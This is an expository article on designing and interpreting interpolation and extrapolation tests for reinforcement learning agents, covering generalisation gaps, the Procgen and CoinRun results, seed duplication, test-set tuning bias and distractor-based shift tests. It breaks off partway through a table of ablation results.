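# Interpolation and extrapolation tests in reinforcement learning: design, normalisation and interpretation

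## Unseen instances, shifted distributions and the terms used for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Anyone who wants to use a trained agent needs to know how well its policy will work in situations it did not train on. Testers commonly run the agent on new situations of the same kind as those in training, or change the kind of situation, for instance by adding clutter to a scene, and measure how far performance drops. Researchers often call the first an interpolation test and the second an extrapolation test, although they disagree on what either word covers.

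### The terms, with a robot arm as the example

Salter, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to move the hand of a simulated robot arm as close as possible to a diamond-shaped object. The diamond is surrounded by distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the task. The agent receives a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels and decides how to turn the arm's joints. At every step, its reward is minus the squared distance between hand and diamond, plus a bonus of 5 when the hand comes within a small set distance. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 20 steps and ends early if the hand reaches the diamond. The return is the total reward over the episode.

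Since the distance term is negative, a poor policy can finish with a return well below zero, and a return of −4 means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is a random agent, which picks actions at random without looking at the image. Salter and colleagues included one and divided each fall in return by the difference between the trained agent's return and the random agent's. This ratio is the normalised fall.

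Before each episode, the simulator places the objects at new points along an arc around the base of the arm, gives everything new textures and materials, and moves the camera. Each resulting scene is an instance. Its context is the full list of settings behind it, and a factor is a single setting that a tester can vary separately, such as the number of distractors.

After training, Salter and colleagues tested the agents on 100 unseen scenes from the training distribution, and on scenes with four or eight more distractors than in training, in colours and textures the agents had never seen. Return hardly changed on the scenes from the training distribution. It fell on the scenes with extra distractors, by an amount that depended heavily on the training method.

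### Why a score on the training environment is not enough

For a long time, most researchers did not run even the milder of these tests. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that it was still customary to train and test on the same environments in the most common benchmarks. Such a benchmark cannot distinguish memorisation from skill. If the diamond were always in the same place, an agent that had stored one fixed sequence of joint movements would score as well as one that had learned to look for the diamond, however many times the test was repeated.

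*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of Zelda, a simple video game, scored close to the maximum on that level but often scored lower than a random policy on others. An agent that had learned nothing useful would have matched the random policy, so a lower score suggests that what the agents had learned on the training level hurt their performance on other levels.

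### Contexts, context sets and the generalisation gap

The standard formal description of such a collection of instances is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier definitions and adds a context to these parts. ("Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test instances.) At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a distribution and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context determines where the episode begins, how the world responds to actions, what earns reward and what the agent observes. Only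 the set of actions is the same across contexts.

In the arm task, the camera angle changes only what the agent sees, the diamond's position changes what earns reward, and a heavier load on the arm would change the dynamics. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the context is a single number, the level seed, from which the game generates the whole level. A programmer could also use a random seed to fix chance events during play, but Kirk and colleagues do not count that seed as context, since nobody controls such chance in the real world.

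Whether the agent observes its context can determine whether any policy could pass the test. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, an agent that cannot see or infer the context earns one half on average, whatever it does. It earns the same in training, so overfitting does not explain its low score.

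Biedenkapp also objects to the assumption that context stays fixed. A robot's battery runs down as it works, and the ground under it changes when it steps off a path onto grass. The proposed remedy is to separate factors that the environment imposes from factors that the agent's behaviour drives. Existing experiments already fit this assumption poorly. In a walking task, Salter and colleagues redrew textures and camera position after every 50 steps of an episode that could run to 300. A tester can treat the whole schedule of redraws as one context, but only if the agent cannot influence it. Battery charge, which falls faster under a wasteful policy, fits better as part of the state.

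A test then needs two sets of contexts, C_train for training and C_test for testing. Let R(π, C) stand for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as:

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In the standard Procgen protocol C_train holds 200 levels, and the test draws on every level the generator can produce.

A small gap does not by itself show that an agent performs well. Suppose agent A averages 9 on its training scenes and 6 on unseen ones, while agent B averages 3 on both. A's gap is 3 and B's is 0, yet A scores twice as high on the unseen scenes. The random agent is the limiting case, because it learns nothing from the training scenes and so has a gap near zero on unseen scenes from the same distribution.

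Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to report test return first and then add the gap. They consider the gap useful because benchmark tasks in this field rarely resemble the eventual application, and someone who takes a method to a new setting may prefer one whose scores drop less over one that scores higher but drops further. This is a fair reason to publish both numbers but a weaker reason to rank agents by the gap, because an agent can shrink its gap just by doing worse in training. When the test instances come from a different distribution, the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the training and test sets.

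### Inside the range, new combinations and outside the range

Level seeds have no structure, so a tester who uses them controls little beyond the number of training levels. Environments with controllable factors allow much more control, and Kirk and colleagues set out a scheme for them that many later studies use. It divides test contexts into three types: those inside the trained range, those that combine values seen only separately in training (which they call combinatorial interpolation), and those outside the range.

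Their worked example varies two factors, friction and gravity. In some training instances, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. If friction is plotted against gravity, the training instances lie along two edges of a square, which meet at the corner where both factors equal 1. The agent never trains with low friction and low gravity together.

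| Friction | Gravity | Label in Kirk and colleagues | Values within their trained range | Inside the convex hull of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | full interpolation | both | yes |
| 1 | 1 | full interpolation | both | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | combinatorial interpolation | both | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | combinatorial interpolation | both | no |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | full extrapolation | gravity only | no |
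| 1.1 | 1.5 | full extrapolation | neither | no |

The last column shows a small inconsistency in the survey. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. Here it is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), so friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 at every point in it. Kirk and colleagues define combinatorial interpolation as the part of this hull that training did not cover, but both of their examples fall outside it, with sums of 1.4 and 1.0. The examples follow a different rule: each factor is within its own trained range, but training never produced the combination. A context of (0.8, 0.8) would qualify under both the definition and this rule. The rule is the better choice for anyone implementing the scheme in code.

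The difficulty of such a test depends partly on how narrow the training was. In the example, friction and gravity never vary together during training, so the agent has no chance to learn that they can. The same test point would be easier if training had covered two broad bands instead of two thin lines. Difficulty also rises with the number of factors that fall outside their training range. Only friction does in the context (0.2, 0.5), but both factors do in (1.1, 1.5), so using one label for both contexts hides a difference in difficulty.

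### Ordered and unordered factors

Friction and the number of distractors have an order, so a test value can lie between two trained values, as four distractors lies between two and six. Object types such as cube and cylinder have no order, so no value lies between them. For such a factor, the trained range and the convex hull are both just the list of values that occurred in training, and a test value is either on that list or new.

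Kirk and colleagues, following earlier work by Ke and colleagues, expect this to affect difficulty. The easiest should be values between the trained values of an ordered factor, followed by unseen combinations that involve an unordered factor, then values beyond the trained range of an ordered factor, and finally entirely new values of an unordered factor. This ranking makes sense as a rule of thumb, because an agent that has coped with two, three and four distractors has at least some evidence about what a fifth would do, while a new type of object may behave in any way.

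A factor can have numerical values and still be unordered. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) work with a factor that equals +1 or −1 and determines whether a motor command pushes one way or the opposite way. The two values have a numerical midpoint, but the control problems they define do not, because the average of the two correct responses is correct for neither. They write that there may be "no valid interpolation" in such settings.

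Their results show how much this can lower the score of an agent that is not given its context. They trained agents by domain randomisation, which means training across many varied instances without giving the agent the context. These agents reached a scaled score of 0.71 on tasks where one policy could serve all contexts, but only 0.41 on tasks that mostly required incompatible responses in different contexts. Both averages pool training and test contexts, so they measure how hard the tasks are for this kind of agent and do not give a generalisation gap. The evaluation follows the scheme of Kirk and colleagues, with 20 contexts for training, 20 others for testing inside the range and 20 more for testing outside it.

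### Why pixels cannot settle what is inside the range

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a model interpolates when a new sample lies inside the convex hull of the training samples, measured on the raw inputs, and extrapolates when it lies outside. They argue that new samples almost never lie inside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. Almost every new sample would then count as extrapolation, making the distinction of little use for such data.

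The underlying result concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. The result holds in the limit, but as a rough guide it gives about 11 trillion points for d = 100. An image from the arm task contains 30,000 numbers, so d would be 30,000 if each number were treated as a dimension.

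Balestriero and colleagues found on synthetic data that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull of the training data depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, not on the number of underlying variables. Images may therefore gain nothing from being generated by only a few such variables. Learned features did not help much either. When the same researchers used 30 of the 512 features that a pretrained image network computes, 14% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images for handwritten digits, and 0% and 1% did for two collections of photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same geometric point and notes that it holds even if the test data come from the training distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

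Both robot-arm tests count as extrapolation by this standard. The standard does not distinguish a scene with the familiar amount of clutter from one with eight strange extra objects, although the agents' returns differed clearly between them. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises. Their argument counts against a definition based on raw inputs, but not against one based on factors.

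Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) write in a footnote to *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that interpolating directly between two images is unlikely to mean anything, but that it would be natural to interpolate the parameters of a model that generates them. For example, if one picture of the arm has the diamond on the left and another has it on the right, averaging the pictures gives two faint diamonds. Averaging the diamond's two angles gives an ordinary scene with the diamond in the middle.

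A milder form of the problem recurs when there are many factors. Suppose a tester draws 200 training contexts with k independent continuous factors, and counts a new context as inside only if each of its values lies between the smallest and largest in the sample. A new context from the same distribution falls within the sampled range on one factor with probability 199/201, and on all of them with probability (199/201)^k. That is about 90% for 10 factors and 61% for 50, so with 50 factors nearly two in five new contexts from the training distribution would count as outside. Judging a context by the ranges in the generator's settings is safer than judging it by the extremes in the sample.

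### Conflicting uses of "interpolation"

Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that the terms interpolation and extrapolation "do not have a single agreed-upon meaning". Salter and colleagues use interpolation for fresh draws from the training distribution. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) uses it for test contexts whose values all fall within the limits of the training values. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ if, for example, an agent trains on scenes with either two or six distractors and is then tested on scenes with four. Four is within the limits, but the training distribution never produces it.

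Rosenfeld and colleagues define interpolation differently, as testing on any mixture of several training distributions. If an agent trains on a batch of scenes with two distractors and a batch with six, a test with only six-distractor scenes would be interpolation, because only the proportions have changed. A test on scenes with four distractors would not be, because no mixture of the two batches contains such scenes.

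*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) departs furthest from these usages. It classifies states, meaning single moments in the environment, rather than contexts. On-policy states are those the trained agent meets when it follows its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those the agent does not meet but some other policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are legal under the environment's rules, but no policy can reach them from that start. The paper calls good performance repetition on on-policy states, interpolation on off-policy states and extrapolation on unreachable states. In each case, the agent's estimate of its future reward must be close to what it actually gets, and its actions must be close to the best possible.

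They departed from the usual split between training and test data because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, and an outside evaluator may have no record of which states it visited. Off-policy states are therefore a doubtful test, since the agent may have seen them during training, but it cannot have visited unreachable states.

### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues applied these definitions to Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid of line segments. The player earns a reward the first time they cover each segment, and the episode ends when they touch one of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could alter the board. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It trained for about 50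 million actions, always from the same starting position.

They put the agent in off-policy states by letting people or other trained agents play the opening, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. They created unreachable states by changing the board before play began: removing enemies, moving one along its track, adding a line segment, filling in one to four segments, or starting the player somewhere else.

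The agent performed badly on the altered boards. In one run, filling a single segment cut the reward tenfold, even though this brought the level closer to completion. When segments were already full or the player began in a new place, the agent mostly stood still and often finished the episode without covering any segment. It also overestimated its future reward in both off-policy and unreachable states. Adding variety to training helped more than any other change tested. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode collected almost twice the reward of the standard agent on the altered boards.

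To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, which could also explain a collapse like this, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each type of altered board. With segments filled in advance, the specially trained agent earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the original board, and with new starting positions it earned 90%. Those boards were still quite playable, so most of the collapse was due to the original policy. The result for boards with fewer enemies is harder to interpret. The specially trained agent earned only 14% there, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier, most likely because this agent trained poorly. These results describe a 2018 agent that had seen one level from one starting point, and they are now useful mainly as a demonstration of method.

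The same test can count as extrapolation under the definitions of Witty and colleagues and as interpolation under those of Salter and colleagues. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability from states to contexts. In one of its tasks, an agent has to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, and the context sets the agent's start, the goal and the positions of the doorways. The agent trained on 200 contexts and was tested on 200 others, each with a combination of goal and doorways that appeared in no training context. The agent cannot move the doorways, so the test contexts are unreachable, which makes the test extrapolation for Witty and colleagues. But Weltevrede and colleagues treat training and test contexts as samples from the same distribution, which makes it interpolation for Salter and colleagues. The same applies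 to the robot arm if it trains on a fixed set of scenes, because moving its joints cannot shift the diamond.

### The usage from here on

From here on, an interpolation test uses instances that the agent did not train on but that come from the training distribution. An extrapolation test uses instances from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in at least one stated factor. Where a study uses either term differently, this is noted.

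This draws the line between interpolation and extrapolation in a different place from some of the sources. Testing on scenes with four distractors after training on two and six counts as extrapolation, and so does testing on the instance with low friction and low gravity, even though each value lies within its trained range. Extrapolation tests can therefore be mild or severe, so the label needs a description of which factors changed and whether the new values fall inside or outside the range seen in training. For the cluttered scenes of Salter and colleagues, that description would be four or eight more distractors than in training, with unseen colours and textures and on arcs of a different radius, but in familiar shapes.

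## Testing on unseen instances from the training distribution

An interpolation test measures how much an agent's score depends on the particular instances it trained on. The test uses new instances from the training distribution, which is everything the generator can produce at its training settings, even if the agent trained on only 200 levels.

### The procedure

The generator is the program that turns a context into an instance. The tester first has to record which factors the generator varies, over what ranges and how often, along with the version of the code. Cobbe and colleagues built the platform game CoinRun for their 2018 experiments. Its generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability, and the difficulty affects the number and size of the sections in a level and the frequency of obstacles. If one of these settings changes between training and testing, the test becomes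 an extrapolation test.

Before any training, the tester divides the contexts into three sets. The agent learns from the training set. The developer uses the tuning set to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide which saved version of the agent to keep. Nobody uses the test set until those choices are final. Many benchmarks supply only training and test sets. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), for example, presents 37 small grid-world tasks, with 2,000 training seeds and 25 evaluation seeds for each task and difficulty. A developer who needs a tuning set can reserve some of the training seeds.

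Then the tester freezes the agent by switching off learning and putting any batch normalisation layers into test mode. Some networks use these layers to rescale their inputs by their average and spread. In the CoinRun experiments, batch normalisation used the current batch of data during training and a stored moving average during testing. If a tester leaves it in training mode, an agent's actions in one episode depend on which other episodes are running at the same time.

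A test also needs a fixed rule for choosing actions. Most of the agents in this section were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and assign a probability to every action. The tester can draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried both rules on the same agents in Miner, one of the Procgen games. On unseen levels the agents averaged 5.93 with drawn actions, about five times the random agent's average of 1.17, but only 0.60 with the most probable action. Keshari also read the evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on unseen levels, and nine of those did not explicitly set the rule in the code that ran the test.

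Finally, the agent stops learning and plays the training and test instances under identical conditions. The average return logged during training is a poor substitute for a fresh run on the training instances, because it mixes episodes from several versions of the policy. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each CoinRun score over 10,000 episodes. An earlier benchmark based on the game Sonic let agents train on the test levels for a million steps, so it measured how fast an agent adapts as well as what it had already learned.

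### How many instances to train on

An agent can train on one instance, on a small fixed set, or on the full distribution except for some instances held out for testing.

An agent trained on a single instance gets no evidence about what can change, and it usually fails on other instances. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained simulated racing drones on single tracks, and these drones completed 0.0% of unseen tracks. When they added one gate along the path such a drone already flew, it crashed, which suggests that it had memorised a trajectory. A drone trained on a changing supply of generated tracks completed 69.8% of the unseen tracks. People designed some of the test tracks, so this was partly an extrapolation test.

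Single-instance training can still be useful when a researcher wants agents that generalise to different degrees. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) is about predicting an agent's generalisation from its network's weights. Each of its agents trained on one small maze and was then tested on 1,000 others.

A small, fixed set of training instances suits comparisons between training methods. The agent sees some variety but can still raise its training return by memorising, so the difference between training and test return shows how much it memorised. The tester can adjust the size of the set until the methods give clearly different results.

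If the agent trains on the whole distribution, it rarely meets the same instance twice and has little to gain from memorising. The test then mainly measures how well it learned the task. Cobbe and colleagues considered this a reasonable substitute for a direct test of generalisation, but preferred a fixed set of training levels because well-chosen settings can speed up learning on unlimited levels without making an agent better at generalising from a few.

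### The CoinRun experiments of 2018

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it. The coin is the only reward, so the average score is equivalent to the percentage of levels solved.

Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and compared Nature-CNN, a simple three-layer network, with the deeper IMPALA-CNN.

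| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

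With 100 training levels, both networks solved over 99% of those levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. The agents with unlimited levels saw about 2 million of the 2^32 possible seeds, so a given test seed had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having appeared in training. For these agents, the gap between training and test performance was within the variation between repeats.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on its network. At 4,000 levels, the gap was under 2 points for IMPALA-CNN but still almost 12 for Nature-CNN. Nature-CNN's gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, but 10 of those points came from a lower training score, so the change in the gap overstates how much the agent improved.

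The gap between training and test performance also depends on the game. In a second environment, RandomMazes, agents saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around them and had to remember where they had been. After training on 16,000 mazes, they solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of unseen ones. The gap did not disappear until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

### Procgen and its 200 levels

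Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. They varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. Because repeating this sweep for every new method would take too much computation, they recommended training on a fixed set of 500 levels for the hard version of each game and 200 for the easy version. The 200-level version, with 25 million training steps, became a convention.

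They also trained agents without random levels. Each agent played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on to the next whenever it completed one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

The original protocol does not exclude the training levels from the test, but later work often does. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for instance, uses levels 0 to 199 for training and levels from 200 onwards for testing. The two protocols give nearly the same score, because 200 levels are a tiny share of the total.

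### Results from 2025 and 2026

Agents trained from scratch still do much worse on unseen Procgen levels than the games allow. According to *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), algorithms such as PPO show significant differences between training and test performance in all 16 games. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) scored agents on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the highest score they considered attainable. Their best PPO agent reached 0.40 on test levels, averaged over the middle half of the results. Its network represents situations in a curved geometry, but a conventional network with the same stabilising measures scored nearly as high, at 0.35.

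Keshari's results differ considerably between games. The agents trained on 200 levels, then played the same test levels as the random agent.

| Game | Training steps | Return on training levels | Return on unseen levels | Random agent on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | −2.66 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
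| Miner | 8 million | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 8 million | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.28 |

In Heist, where a solved level is worth 10 points, the agents solved 69% of the training levels but only 30% of the unseen ones, about as many as a random agent. Agents trained for only 8 million steps scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on unseen ones, so the extra training helped only on the training levels. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length may not be the only cause of the difference.

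CoinRun has the smallest gap in the table, at 0.02, but the agents solved only about 57% of levels in either set. They had trained briefly and with a non-standard set-up. Ranking agents by the gap alone would place them above the StarPilot agents, which performed far better relative to chance.

Berseth normalises Agentick scores so that a random agent gets 0 and a hand-written reference program gets 1. PPO agents, each trained for 2 million steps on one task at one difficulty, averaged 0.287 on the evaluation seeds. The highest score was 0.447, from a small language model fine-tuned on the reference programs' play. A low score on unseen seeds can result from poor learning or from memorising the training seeds, and distinguishing the two would require a score on the training seeds.

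Results on unseen instances can also improve without more training instances. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained several new networks to imitate a trained agent on data from the same training environments, then averaged their outputs. The combined policy could do significantly better than the original agent on unseen environments. The imitators had no additional environments, so part of the original shortfall must have come from how the agent had learned.

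### Why continuous randomisation leaves little to find

Many robotics researchers create a new instance for every training episode, so any fall in score on the interpolation test will almost certainly be small. If the tester freezes such an agent and measures both its training score and its test score on fresh draws from the same generator, the two scores have the same expected value for any policy, good or bad.

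The tester can instead record the actual training contexts and replay them, which can reveal memorisation. But an agent that has seen millions of instances once each, such as one trained on unlimited CoinRun levels, has had little opportunity to memorise any of them. For the same reason, one would expect the small drop in performance on unseen scenes in the robot-arm study by Salter and colleagues.

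The check is still worth making because the training may have been less varied than the developer believes. If a programming error gives every parallel copy of the simulator the same seed, 64 copies produce no more variety than one. The agent may then have trained repeatedly on a small set of scenes, and comparing its performance on replayed and fresh contexts could reveal this. A drop in performance on the fresh contexts can also reveal a difference between the training and test software, such as batch normalisation in the wrong mode or images scaled differently.

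Some training methods choose instances according to the agent's progress, so the return logged during training comes from a changing mix of easy and hard instances. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) therefore tracks the agent's return on levels drawn from a fixed randomised distribution. The interpolation score is also the baseline for an extrapolation test. Without it, a tester who adds distractors to a scene cannot tell how much of the drop in score would also have occurred on unseen scenes without distractors.

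### Different seeds, same level

Testers often treat a new seed as proof of a new instance. This fails when the generator has few distinct layouts. Suppose that it has 1,000, all equally likely, and that training draws 3,000 seeds. The probability that training missed a given layout is

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

About 950 of the 1,000 layouts will have come up in training, so around 190 of 200 new test seeds will produce layouts the agent has already seen.

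Fresh seeds can produce layouts the agent saw in training, and this overlap can hide a large amount of memorisation. If the agent averages 10 on layouts it has seen and 4 on those it has not, the true gap is 6. If 95% of the fresh seeds produce layouts it has seen, the test average is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, and the apparent gap is only 0.3.

How often a test layout repeats a training layout depends on the ratio of training draws to possible layouts. *Leveraging weights signals* used different seeds to separate training and test mazes, but trained each agent on only one maze. Even if only 1,000 mazes were possible, about one of each agent's 1,000 tests would have repeated its training maze. With 2,000 training seeds, as in Agentick, and 1,000 possible layouts, only 14% of test draws would give layouts not seen in training. Berseth says that Agentick's generator produces a unique layout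 for every seed. Anyone using a small grid world can check directly whether their generator does the same.

To look for duplicates, the tester generates a large sample of instances and compares their full starting states. Comparing only the first images can miss duplicates, because a change of wall colour makes two copies of the same maze look different. It can also treat different levels as duplicates. In Procgen's Chaser, the level seed also determines the enemies' later decisions, so levels that look the same at the start can play out differently.

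Even a modest sample is informative because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A sample of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so a generator with 1,000 equally likely layouts would produce about five matches. A sample of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs. If none match, the tester can be 95% confident that the generator has at least 17 million layouts, assuming they are equally likely. Research on level generators already includes such counts. For example, *Path of Destruction* (2022) gives the percentage of duplicates among the levels its networks generated.

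When some layouts are more common than others, the Good–Turing estimate uses the share of training draws whose layout occurred exactly once. This is approximately the share of fresh draws that will have a new layout. In the example with 1,000 layouts, about 149 of the 3,000 training draws would have layouts that occurred only once, which again gives 5%.

Removing the repeats after training is a weak remedy, since it leaves only about 50 unseen layouts in the example. If layouts differ in frequency, the remaining ones are also mostly rare, so they no longer represent the training distribution. Assigning layouts to the training, tuning and test sets before training begins is better. One way is to choose each layout's set from its hash (a short code derived from the data), so that identical layouts always end up in the same set.

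When test instances nearly duplicate training instances, experimenters must decide which ones count as new. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) built two test sets for a four-room grid like the one described earlier. One contained reachable situations, made by changing only the agent's position and direction in each training layout, and the other contained unreachable situations, made by also changing the doorways. They reported the two scores separately, which is more informative than pooling them.

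### Tuning on the test set

A developer who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set to make training decisions. That score is biased upwards, even though the agent never trained on the test levels. If 20 settings are equally good and each test score has an independent random error of about 5 percentage points, the highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true value by about 9 points on average.

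Published studies do not always separate tuning from testing. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different strengths of two regularisation methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They identified the most effective strengths from the final training and test scores and did not mention a separate tuning set. With 10,000 test episodes per score, the resulting bias is probably small compared with the gaps they found. In the drone study, Green and colleagues report each method's maximum score on the evaluation tracks. This tends to inflate every method's result, but hardly enough to explain a difference between 69.8% and 0.0%.

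Public test seeds create a similar risk. They let others reproduce a result exactly, but also let a developer train on the test instances, knowingly or not. An organiser who wants to rule this out can keep a second set of seeds private.

### Tests that cannot separate agents

A test that nearly every agent passes is of little use for comparing them. In the CoinRun table, the three groups of IMPALA-CNN agents trained on at least 8,000 levels all averaged between 97.3 and 98.3 on unseen levels. Repeats of the same experiment varied by up to a point, so the test could not reliably rank the groups. With 500 training levels, the two networks differed by only about 1 point on the training levels but by almost 10 on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the hard Procgen games because agents were just beginning to generalise at around that number.

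A test can also be too hard for the agents. Two Heist agents that both score near chance on unseen levels may have different generalisation gaps, but only because one scored higher in training. A pilot run with a standard agent helps to avoid tests that are too easy or too hard. If its test score is close to the maximum or to a random agent's score, the tester should change the number of training instances or the difficulty of the generator before comparing methods.

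### What a pass establishes

An agent passes if its return on unseen instances is close to its return on training instances and well above a random agent's. If the test instances really were new, passing shows that the agent's performance does not depend on memorising particular instances.

Testing on unseen instances from the training distribution cannot show how the agent would cope if something that was constant throughout training changed. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and one that simply runs right can get the same score on any number of unseen levels. A later experiment moved the coin to find out which behaviour agents had learned. Success on generated levels also may not carry over to levels that people design. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* found that whether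 it did depended heavily on the generator. For this reason, *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* gives the solve rate on hand-designed levels separately from the return on generated ones.

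## Building a shifted test by adding distractor objects

Testers often add irrelevant objects to a scene to see how an agent performs when something that stayed constant in training changes. They choose this method because the task can stay the same while the image becomes more confusing. But the new objects have their own colours and positions, and they can hide the target or block the agent's path. Any of these can lower the return.

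### The attention-privileged study

Salter and colleagues tested a training method, attention-privileged reinforcement learning, on three simulated tasks. One was the robot-arm task, JacoReach. In another, NavWorld, a circular agent crosses a flat scene to reach a triangle. It earns 1 point if it gets close enough within 20 steps and nothing otherwise. The distractors are shapes with four or more sides, and they cannot block the agent. In the third, Walker2D, a two-legged figure has to walk forward while staying upright. Walker2D has no distractors, so it had an interpolation test but no extrapolation test.

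Like JacoReach, NavWorld varied its scenes in training. Every episode had new positions, orientations and colours for the objects and a new background colour. The number of distractors stayed the same in both tasks.

The method uses information that is available in a simulator but not on a deployed robot. It trains two agents together. One receives the exact state of the simulation, such as joint angles and object positions, and the other receives only images. Each has an attention mask, which multiplies every part of its input by a number between 0 and 1. The state-based agent learns which objects it can ignore. Because the simulator provides the pixels that each object covers, the method can convert the state-based agent's mask into a mask for the image, which the image agent learns to reproduce. Both agents also learn from a shared store of experience, but only the image agent is tested.

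The two main baselines also use the simulator's state during training, but without attention masks. In the asymmetric baseline, the policy receives images, while a second network that estimates future reward receives the state. The state-predicting baseline adds a layer that predicts the state from the image. Salter and colleagues also tested versions of their own method with one part removed (ablations).

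They trained each version with five seeds and tested it on 100 scenes of each kind. These are the normalised falls on the JacoReach extrapolation test, which added four or eight distractors:

| Version | Fall |
|---|---|
| Full method | 11% |
| Ablation: no shared experience | 15% |
| Ablation: mask hides only the background | 27% |
| Asymmetric baseline | 42% |
| State-predicting baseline | 48% |
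| Ablation: mask learned without guidance from the state-reading agent | 51% |

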